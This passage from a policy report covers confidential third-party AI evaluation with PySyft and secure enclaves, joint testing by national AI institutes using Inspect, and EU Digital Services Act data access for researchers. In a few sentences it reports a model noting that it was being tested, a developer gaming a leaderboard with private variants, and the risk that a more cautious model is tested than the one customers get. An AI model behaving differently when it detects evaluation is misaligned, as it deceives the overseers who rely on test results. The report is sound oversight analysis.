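The servers also applied differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person. Each query uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. If the budget is 1 and each query uses 0.1, the researcher gets ten queries, even if the tenth reveals something that needs an eleventh. The company sets the budget, so it influences how far an investigation can go.

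*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports one finding, that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. The result came from real company data, but the subject was much milder than terrorism, and Dailymotion had reviewed the question and the code before allowing the query to run.

The OpenMined case study concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI. Two willing companies and four researchers are too little evidence for that conclusion. The case study also says PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. Beers and Toner are similarly optimistic, and their research centre, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was an early funder of OpenMined.

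### A rehearsal with Anthropic, 2024

The next pilot added the enclave and treated the evaluator's questions as confidential. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes this trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial put no real secrets at risk. It used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's confidential questions.

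Anthropic and the institute each set up a PySyft server, and the enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud. A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and data. After both organisations read and approved the code, the servers sent the encrypted model and questions to the enclave, and the researcher received the result.

With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so about 96 percent of the time went on writing and agreeing on the test. The pilot was also meant to consider how long each organisation needed to get internal permission to take part, but its report gives no figure. The 28 minutes is therefore a minimum for a tiny test between partners who had already settled everything else.

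The trial left some secrets exposed. Anthropic could read the institute's test code, and Bucknall and colleagues object that the evaluator could see the model's architecture. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow, and suggested something like the lock icon that shows a website is secure.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first PySyft tests of a commercial model in which both sides had real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and promises not to log prompts had long kept outsiders' questions confidential. Google also wanted technical protection, to give people more reason to believe the scores.

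The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest of a family that was more than a year old. The first evaluator was AVERI, a research institute whose director, Miles Brundage, led the work on the four assurance levels. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. In a second test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

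Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its test, which fits AEF-1's condition that the evaluator should control the analysis. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers. Neither published a safety score, so the public learned a good deal about the method but not how safe the model was.

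The pilot fell short of its design in three ways. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code was neither inspected nor on the approved list, and AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

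These gaps weakened the evaluators' protection, while Google's weights stayed on its own cloud throughout. AVERI had to rely on a Google service to confirm that a Google machine was running the agreed software, and only Google could read some of that software. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but the statement by Isaac and colleagues that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is stronger than the technical report supports.

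Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 percent, a figure from Nvidia's 2023 work on its H100 chip rather than from the Gemini tests. They report no running time, staff hours or cost, but say the main bottleneck is now the human work of legal agreements and code review. Beers and Toner had earlier been more optimistic, writing that the Dailymotion pilot avoided the need for extensive legal review. Dailymotion had shared the results of queries on its logs, whereas Google was loading a commercial model into a machine alongside another organisation's code.

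### What a secret test can miss

Hiding the questions protects a test from contamination but doesn't make it a good test. MLCommons cautions that a good AILuminate result means only that the benchmark found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to assess, so the prompts differ from what real users type. Scores also vary with the choice of prompts and with errors in automatic grading. AVERI's staff evaluated the Gemini answers, which may have reduced the grading errors but would not have made the prompts more realistic.

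Bad questions are harder to catch when they are secret, because outsiders cannot examine them. Bucknall and colleagues find this objection compelling. They suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators' quality, and that evaluators could be more open about tests in less sensitive areas.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, even if its developer has never seen the questions. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model mentioned more often than its predecessors that it was being tested. An enclave can't prevent this, since the model has to read the prompt to answer it.

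Some ways of gaming a benchmark don't require seeing the questions. Trask and colleagues begin their report with a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* identifies the company as Meta. Keeping the prompts secret would not have prevented this, because the company needed only the scores to choose the best one. The evaluator would have to limit the number of attempts or publish every score.

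Testing a model in an enclave also does not show that customers get the same model. Bucknall and colleagues expect that cryptography may eventually prove that the two match. Until then, an evaluator has to trust that the developer did not prepare a more cautious version for the test.

### From pilots to routine use

On the three-grade scale of adoption, developers and evaluators have implemented double-blind testing with PySyft but do not use it routinely. The software works on more than one company's cloud, since the 2024 pilot ran on Microsoft's and the 2026 tests ran on Google's. But both relied on Nvidia's H100 and on attestation services run by the companies that supplied the technology. In 2024, unlike in 2026, neither the developer nor the evaluator owned the cloud. According to the 2024 report, anyone could run an attestation service. An independent one could therefore remove a weakness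 of the Google pilot without new hardware.

The labour will be harder to reduce. For comparison, NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, a different Google system for confidential processing. The review did not cover the underlying confidential computing platform. Few evaluators could do this much work for every test. If ten of them could rely on the same review, it would take the equivalent of ten person-days each, and a common standard should make such savings possible. Each developer's own code for running its models would still need checking, and again after significant changes.

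Publishing the code can make the checking easier. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the AI company Cohere plans to open the full software stack of its enclave service so independent auditors can confirm that the service doesn't log or leak data. Google would have to do something similar, or rebuild its code from open components, before an evaluator could fully verify a test like AVERI's.

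The Gemini test fitted on a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 of these chips just to hold its weights. The 2024 report warns that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. Slides published by USENIX (2026), a computing association, show that another of Google's enclave systems was still running a model of 4 billion parameters on ordinary processors. Speed and memory were a significant challenge for models above 20 billion parameters.

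The Gemini tests also gave evaluators only black-box access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists many tests that need more access, such as changing a model's internal activity to see how its behaviour shifts, or searching for hidden backdoors. It describes "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run whatever processes they like on a model without copying its parameters. Enclaves seem well suited to this because evaluators can send their code to the weights.

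However, detailed readings of a model's internals may help someone reconstruct it, so a developer will want to restrict what leaves the enclave. Getting code approved could also be slow, because this kind of research proceeds by trial and error, and researchers choose each experiment based on earlier results. If every new script took as long to agree on as the test in the 2024 pilot, about 27 minutes, 50 scripts would take more than 22 hours of both sides' time. Developers could instead approve whole categories of code in advance, but they would have to accept more risk.

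Enclaves might one day help audit company records as well. *Auditor in a box* proposes running an open-source language model inside one so that an outside auditor can repeatedly check a company's internal practices. The PySyft pilots did not attempt this.

Philanthropy has paid for much of the work so far. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits the funder Coefficient Giving with taking PySyft from early prototypes to the Gemini tests. Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta were among PySyft's early supporters, so Google helped fund software that now protects evaluators from it, though outsiders can at least inspect the source code. AVERI took no payment for its test. The pilots therefore provide little evidence of whether anyone would pay for such tests regularly.

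Few frontier developers have taken part. Anthropic supplied a stand-in model, and Google DeepMind offered one of its smaller models. Demand from ordinary customers may bring in more developers, because a business that wants to hide its data from an AI company needs much the same protection as an evaluator with secret questions. According to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), OpenAI said in November that it was testing a service with this kind of protection. An evaluator could use the service to run secret prompts without negotiating a special arrangement, but would get no deeper access than any other customer.

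Such services will still need scrutiny. Miller also describes a campaign in which a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in enclaves.

The US government may help turn this work into a standard. NIST's *Announcement* (2026), released on 27 March, says the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined. They will use PySyft to study how to evaluate AI when the models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential, and the findings will inform voluntary standards and best practices. The announcement names no AI developer and sets no date for a standard, and its examples concern effects on workers and productivity, not dangerous capabilities. Still, a government specification would let other groups write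 compatible software, so confidential audits would no longer depend on one nonprofit and its donors.

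## Joint testing by national AI institutes

Evaluators can agree on methods without waiting for developers, and governments have been trying to do so since November 2024. That month, nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which connects the public bodies that test advanced models. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK is coordinating the network's work in 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

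By October 2026 the network had published three joint testing exercises, which were intended to compare testing methods, not to rank models. Most of the models were open-weight (anyone can download them), so the institutes did not have to negotiate access to them with a developer. The exercises are therefore evidence about whether evaluators can agree on how to test, but not about whether developers will give them access.

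### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024) gives the model's scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in the UK's and 96.4 in the US's, even though all three institutes had shown it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

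The institutes shared their code and logs to find out why their scores differed. They had set different limits on the length of the model's output, and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. After they aligned both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. Someone who saw only the original scores might have concluded that Singapore had tested a worse model.

The scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, ranged from 73.3 for the UK to 82.7 for the US. They differed because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts, and the US team had spent extra time optimising its own. Before institutes can compare scores, they have to agree whether to measure what a casual user would see, which a basic prompt shows better, or what the model can do, which an optimised prompt shows better.

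### Agreeing in advance

In the second exercise, in February 2025, the UK led tests of hacking ability. The participants agreed on their prompts beforehand and all used the UK's Inspect software framework. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this sped up the review of results, but doesn't estimate the time saved.

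Singapore and Japan led the other half of the exercise, which tested whether safeguards work equally well in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes produced over 6,000 translated prompts. Singapore ran them all on its open-source platform, Moonshot, and used another language model as a judge. People at each institute then checked the judge's decisions using Singapore's annotation guide.

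The judge and the human reviewers disagreed in more than 5 percent of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9 percent of cases in Japanese. The disagreements most often arose when the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

What some prompts tested also depended on national law. One question about intellectual property concerned T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that its copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The same prompt could therefore test a model's willingness to help with infringement in one country and be a legal request in another.

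The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Translators had to adapt the tools as well as the tasks, because a tool could fail if they translated a name in the task but not in the tool.

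Such failures can make a model look safer than it is. One model scored 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information. The Canadian analysts suspected that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expect models to become less safe in the language as their abilities improve. The two automated judges used in this exercise differed from human judgments in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

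The UK, Australia and the EU ran the hacking tests in Inspect with a common baseline: ten attempts per task, the same token limit and the same temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Even so, the two models were not running under equivalent conditions. One had additional settings that excluded unlikely words, and the other did not. When the testers raised the temperature, the unrestricted model's performance fell while the other's barely changed. (The report's closing recommendations accidentally swap the two models.)

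A mistake in a shared test can also affect everyone who uses it. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mismatch caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. Three institutes that ran this task would all get the same misleading result, and their agreement might make it look more reliable.

### Inspect as a common format

UK AISI released Inspect as free, open-source software in May 2024. According to its documentation, a test has three parts. The dataset holds the questions and the correct answers or grading instructions. The solver may simply send each question to the model, or it may use tools and several rounds of reasoning. The scorer grades the result by comparing text or by asking another model.

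The example in Inspect's documentation tests whether a model understands false beliefs. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry after Noah has left, and the model has to predict where Hannah will look for it (the pantry). After writing the test once, an evaluator can run it on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google by changing the model's name in a one-line command. Inspect also saves a log of each run, so another institute can read what the model wrote and check how the scorer graded it.

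Inspect is thus a converter in the economists' sense, so it can use only what each company's interface offers. It has still been widely adopted. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* says the evaluator was at first sceptical because of the cost of switching. After a three-month trial it dropped its own framework, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves", and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR's *Vivaria* recommends that new projects use Inspect instead of Vivaria, METR's own tool. Anthropic's Petri, which tests models' alignment, is an extension of Inspect. The US institute uses Inspect Evals, a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests, according to its maintainers' page on the funding site Manifund.

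Of the three grades of adoption, Inspect has reached routine use among leading evaluators, while AEF-1, the evaluators' written standard, has only reached endorsement. One reason is that working code can be useful to its first adopter. In the adoption game described earlier, a developer that adopted a standard alone lost 10 points. Suppose an evaluator also loses 10 points by switching to Inspect but saves 12 points' worth of programming. It gains 2 points even if nobody else switches, and more as others contribute tests and fix bugs. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, reports more than 240 contributors to the main software.

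Another reason is that evaluators can adopt Inspect without needing anything new from developers, whereas AEF-1 requires developers to provide access, information and time. The comparison therefore somewhat overstates the advantage of code. It suggests that evaluators will readily share tools that save them work, but not that developers would adopt an access interface just because one existed.

Free software still needs money and staff. Jay, who heads technology and standards for Inspect Evals, says the nonprofit Arcadia Impact maintains the collection under contract to the UK institute. Users also need computers, secure places to run untrusted code, and a way to manage their calls to model providers. The Engineering Playbook is meant to help them build this, because most teams have had to do so from scratch.

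### The July 2026 guidance

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of these lessons into written advice when they met in Seoul in July 2026. The resulting *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations, mainly of model capabilities, but leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and the interpretation of results. It is for third-party evaluators and sets no terms for the access developers should give them.

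To address the SQuAD problem, the guidance sensibly recommends that evaluators always grade different models' answers in the same way, but allows them to vary the prompts to find each model's best performance. Evaluators should also record the model version, provider, exact code version and all relevant settings, and keep complete logs. The guidance names both Inspect and Moonshot as suitable frameworks, so the network has not chosen between them.

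The guidance recommends dividing each test into separate sets so that evaluators don't tune prompts to the questions they will report on. A handful of questions are for early exploration, 70 to 80 percent are for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent are for the final score. This prevents an inflated score, but a small final set can make the result very imprecise. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post by Canada's institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent. If the evaluator kept only 20 questions for the final score and the model answered 16 correctly, the interval would be about 58 to 92 percent. The guidance acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

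Members discussed a template for evaluation reports in San Diego in late 2025 but had not agreed on how flexible it should be. A strict template makes reports easier to compare, but evaluations vary widely, and the Canadian post warns that too much rigidity could encourage gaming. It proposes that every report should include at least the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest.

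The Canadian institute favours openness by default but would withhold dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, and enough test questions to keep developers from training on them. The number to withhold is still under debate. The institute would give the public the least detail. Trusted bodies, such as the network's members, could receive more under controls, and developers might need a full account of the weaknesses in their models. The post leaves these decisions to the evaluator and does not discuss what should happen if a developer objects to publication.

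The guidance also leaves open which steps evaluators with little money should prioritise and whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will next work on best practices, particularly for agents.

### Who controls a shared test

Even when institutes share a testing method, a few of them can still make most of the decisions. Adan and colleagues studied this using a framework they call PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computers, data, funding and model access. Access refers to the terms on which evaluators get these resources, and adequacy to whether the resources are good enough for the purpose. Independence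 refers to whether evaluators can choose, run, publish and continue their work without someone else's approval.

PAAI was first applied to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Projects whose African teams controlled the design but not the infrastructure reached partial independence at most. AfroBench, for example, covered 64 African languages but ran on credits from Google and OpenAI. Only two projects reached high independence. One of them, a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours of processor time, which a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for.

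This result depends partly on definitions. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team without infrastructure could hardly score well. They also treat a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. But grants also expire, and Sunbird would need another to continue.

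They then coded the roles of all ten network members in the joint exercises:

| Exercise | Institutes that led | Institutes that ran models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | Singapore, UK, US |
| February 2025 | Singapore, UK, Japan | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Singapore, UK, Australia, France, South Korea, EU |

The institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Adan and colleagues argue that shared access can widen participation without shifting control, and Kenya is their clearest example. In the second exercise, Kenya's staff reviewed and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own method. There is no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise.

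The table supports only part of the argument. Practical experience spread, as the number of institutes running models doubled from three to six, but Singapore and the UK led all three exercises and only two others ever joined them in leading one. National wealth does not fully explain the pattern, because Canada has no record of running models and its role was close to Kenya's.

Adan and colleagues also observe that in the third exercise the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, languages whose speakers had little control over the tests. They do not claim that one caused the other, and the second exercise suggests caution because Japan helped lead it, yet the judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese. Kiswahili was not among the six languages in which the disagreement rate exceeded 5 percent. The amount and quality of text available for training the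 judges may matter more than who ran the test.

All of this evidence comes from published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants'. An institute could have run a model without the documents mentioning it. The documents also cannot show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run models, and either might have preferred to specialise in languages and analysis. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants to find out how they divided the work.

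They recommend that each participant lead at least one category of tests (including the scoring), receive computing power and model access directly, and be free to reuse the tools and data afterwards. Free software already provides some of this. The prompts from the multilingual exercise are public, as are Moonshot and the two models tested, so Kenya's institute could repeat that work without Singapore's help if it had the computers. The institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power. Other members could help pay for computing power, but Kenya would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

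## The EU Digital Services Act's common route to platform data

Every evaluator described so far has needed a developer's permission to examine anything that is not public. By contrast, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give data to outside researchers, who apply for non-public data through a single portal. The Act also requires an independent audit of each of these services every year. Both obligations apply to ChatGPT from December 2026.

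### Access that companies could withdraw

Before the DSA, researchers relied on whatever data the companies chose to offer. The most ambitious scheme was Social Science One, which the academics Gary King and Nathaniel Persily founded in 2018. Facebook agreed to supply data on the links its users shared, charitable foundations paid for the research, and academics chose the projects. Facebook took almost two years to work out how to release the data without compromising users' privacy, and delivered the main dataset in February 2020. In 2021 it admitted that the data had left out about half of its American users.

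Two other sources worked well for years. Twitter (now X) gave academics free use of its API, an interface through which programs can request data in bulk. CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Meta, showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter withdrew its free research API in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi) adds that X now charges high fees for its API and that TikTok's research API is buggy and incomplete.

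All of these arrangements ran into problems despite good design. Social Science One, for example, had independent academics and outside funding but could not make Facebook deliver data on time.

### Following a request through the system

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates each one as a "very large" online platform or search engine. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from these services. Under Article 40(12), they ask the company directly for public data, such as posts. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, and a public authority decides who gets it.

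That authority is a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that each member state appoints to enforce the Act. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision. For most platforms this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) put the regulator's share at 15 of the 25 services then designated.

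A request begins on the DSA data access portal, which opened in late October 2025. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven things that applicants must show:

1. They belong to a research organisation.
2. They are independent of commercial interests.
3. They have disclosed their funding.
4. They can keep the data secure and confidential.
5. The data and the time they want are necessary and proportionate.
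6. The research concerns systemic risks in the EU, or measures to reduce them.
7. They will publish the results free of charge.

The systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and minors, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or directly to the coordinator in the country where the platform is based. A home coordinator adds an initial assessment and forwards the application to the platform's coordinator, but cannot decide it.

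If the deciding coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request". This formal demand sets the start and end dates for access and the conditions under which the researchers will see the data. The coordinator also publishes an overview on the portal.

The platform cannot simply refuse, but it can ask the coordinator to amend the request on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that sharing the data would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and explains that commercial considerations may justify tighter conditions but not an automatic refusal. A platform that disagrees with the coordinator's ruling can request mediation at its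 own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and its ruling stands if mediation fails.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Ask for an amendment | Platform | 15 days |
| Rule on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Request mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Appoint a mediator and start | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days |
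| Complete the mediation | Coordinator and platform | 40 working days |

These limits add up to 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. About four of those months come after the coordinator approves the application. If the coordinator declined mediation, that period would fall to about one month.

The platform then delivers the data as the coordinator has specified. It might transfer files, open an API, or give the researchers access to a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where they can analyse data but not take it away. The environment's operator has to supply enough computing power for the project, much as AI developers are expected to under AEF-1. Platforms also have to provide codebooks and changelogs that explain the data, and may not restrict standard analytical tools in ways that hinder the research.

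### One procedure, many negotiations

The 2025 regulation mainly standardises the procedure for getting access. All applicants use the same portal, must meet the same conditions and face the same deadlines, and every reasoned request has the same basic contents. It does not prescribe a common data format or technical interface. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data with suggested access conditions, but the catalogues need not be complete and do not bind the coordinator or the researchers. The coordinator decides the security measures and legal terms, including any confidentiality agreement, for each project.

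This limits how much work the portal can save. Bruns (2026) points out in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each one. If ten research teams each wanted data from six platforms, they would file 60 applications, the same as the number of separate arrangements in the earlier example of developers and auditors. The forms would at least be the same, and teams could use the published overview of one successful request as a model for the next.

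Setting some conditions individually makes sense because the data that researchers can request range from advertising prices to records of what individual people have viewed. Security rules strict enough for viewing histories would be excessive for prices. But the Commission could have defined a few tiers of sensitivity, like the access levels for AI evaluations, with standard conditions for each, and left only unusual requests to be negotiated.

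A British taskforce has considered a more centralised design, in which an independent intermediary would give researchers data they cannot collect themselves. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, says this would make researchers less dependent on individual arrangements with platforms. It would also take the longest to build, so the taskforce recommends developing it alongside two other methods: automatically collecting public web pages and asking users to donate their data.

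### Forty-nine applications and no approvals

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported the next day that no researcher had obtained access, although a Commission official said regulators were getting closer to granting it.

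On 16 September 2026, Bruns wrote in notes on a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS that coordinators had still not approved a single application under Article 40(4). Although the mechanism had the force of law, it had therefore not reached the grade of "implemented" more than ten months after the portal opened.

Goanta and Iamnitchi describe how one of the first applications failed. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities wanted to study how political content made money on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for some public data that was hard to get through TikTok's API, and for non-public material such as posts that users had reported and the company's internal enforcement guidelines. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened.

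The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, on five of seven counts. It found that the team had not:

- proved that they qualified as vetted researchers;
- said enough about their independence from commercial interests;
- shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements;
- justified the data and the time frames they wanted; or
- explained what they would publish, given the data protection concerns.

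Some of these failures had little to do with the merits of the research. All three applicants worked full time at universities, but they could not prove it because their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the Irish regulator accepts. They had also assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply, but learned that the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion in an Irish procedure.

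The timing did not help either, because the Irish regulator published its guidance for applicants in February 2026, the month of the rejection, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. The applicants' own account shows that the regulator turned them down at the vetting stage, although Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* attributes the refusal to TikTok. TikTok therefore never had to respond to a reasoned request, and platforms may still resist such requests when they receive them.

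Goanta and Iamnitchi believe that they applied too soon and that the data's sensitivity justifies a heavy burden of proof. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure run by the whole university, with help from its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. Few researchers can easily call on all these people, and teams that span several universities also need contracts that settle who is liable for a leak. The Irish regulator also has limited staff, and it oversees most of the platforms.

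In the adoption game described earlier, a legal mandate stops companies from waiting for one another, because all of them have to take part. It does not supply the staff to process applications, and a single regulator can delay applications across a whole continent. Waiting times should fall as guidance improves and applicants learn from one another, but how much they fall will also depend on whether Ireland and the other states hire enough people.

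### Public data, with enforcement

Researchers have had more success with public data under Article 40(12), although each platform runs its own application process and there is no common portal. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) surveyed the platforms' access programmes, interviewed 19 researchers about them, and found significant challenges in getting data. According to Democracy Reporting International (2025), the design of most application forms may effectively exclude journalists. TikTok also confines civil society groups to a "clean room", a restricted online workspace that the organisation says prevents meaningful analysis.

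However, regulators and courts have begun to enforce this part of the Act. The Commission has accepted binding commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress, and its first fine under the DSA, against X, partly concerned researchers' access. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* explains that the decision treats access charges as an unlawful restriction, particularly where the company offers researchers no alternative. A platform also cannot turn researchers away solely because they lack an institutional affiliation. In October 2025, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* announced similar provisional findings against two more companies.

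Researchers can also sue for access. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to its public data through its API until 30 June, without quotas, for research on the Hungarian elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the case. Two days after the order, the Irish regulator rejected the TikTok application.

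The contrast suggests that a right researchers can enforce directly may improve access more than a common form does. The comparison is imperfect, though, because public posts raise fewer privacy problems than internal records, which a court might be much less willing to order a company to hand over.

### What counts as "data"

Article 40 gives researchers access to "data", but neither the DSA nor the 2025 regulation defines the word. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms can therefore narrow the term to aggregated, anonymised numbers in datasets they already have. She examined the regulatory texts, the catalogues platforms have published since November 2025, and ten submissions to the Commission's consultation on the draft regulation. The submissions covered 15 of the 25 designated services.

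Amazon and Booking.com argued that "data" should mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data at all. Meta said that companies should not have to create new data, for example by building software to record something they do not already log. Amazon and Booking.com's definition would exclude documents such as TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines, which Goanta and Iamnitchi's team requested in its application.

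The regulation's own examples are broader and include individual users' engagement histories, the results of A/B tests (which compare versions of a feature on different groups of users), and changelogs for content moderation systems. These examples appear in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, so they help with interpretation but do not settle the question.

The companies' data catalogues also vary. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly link to existing datasets and APIs, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu publish tables of mostly numerical measures. Zalando, a fashion retailer, has the widest range, including A/B tests and documents about moderation. Bruns' notes describe the catalogues in general as underdeveloped and highly superficial.

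Vague wording can also help researchers by letting them request data that nobody thought to list. *Seeing in the dark* argues for reading the access provisions broadly, since researchers have to request data from systems they only partly understand. The coordinator decides what a request may cover, regardless of what the catalogue lists. But until coordinators approve some requests, there are no precedents for a broad reading, and applicants have little to rely on except the company's own description of its data.

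Meta's objection is the hardest to answer. Building new recording systems for every research team could be expensive, and the Act lets a platform ask for a data request to be amended if it does not have the data. But if researchers can request only existing records, a company can reduce scrutiny by recording less. Similarly, an AI auditor cannot inspect decision logs that a developer never kept. A standard for audit access would need to specify which records developers must create as well as which ones they must share.

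### Privacy and security objections

According to Bruns, platforms told the Commission that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. The concern has a precedent in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which began when an academic used a personality quiz to gather information on tens of millions of Facebook users and passed it to a political consultancy. A record of everything a person watched or clicked on could reveal their health, religion or sexuality, even if it omitted their name.

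Bruns' notes also include the reply that the same platforms regularly sell data to paying customers. This reply is strong for public posts, which X sells access to through its API, but weaker for private viewing histories. X also rejected researchers from outside the EU, citing data protection, but the Commission found no basis for this in Article 40(12), which requires only that the research concern risks in the EU.

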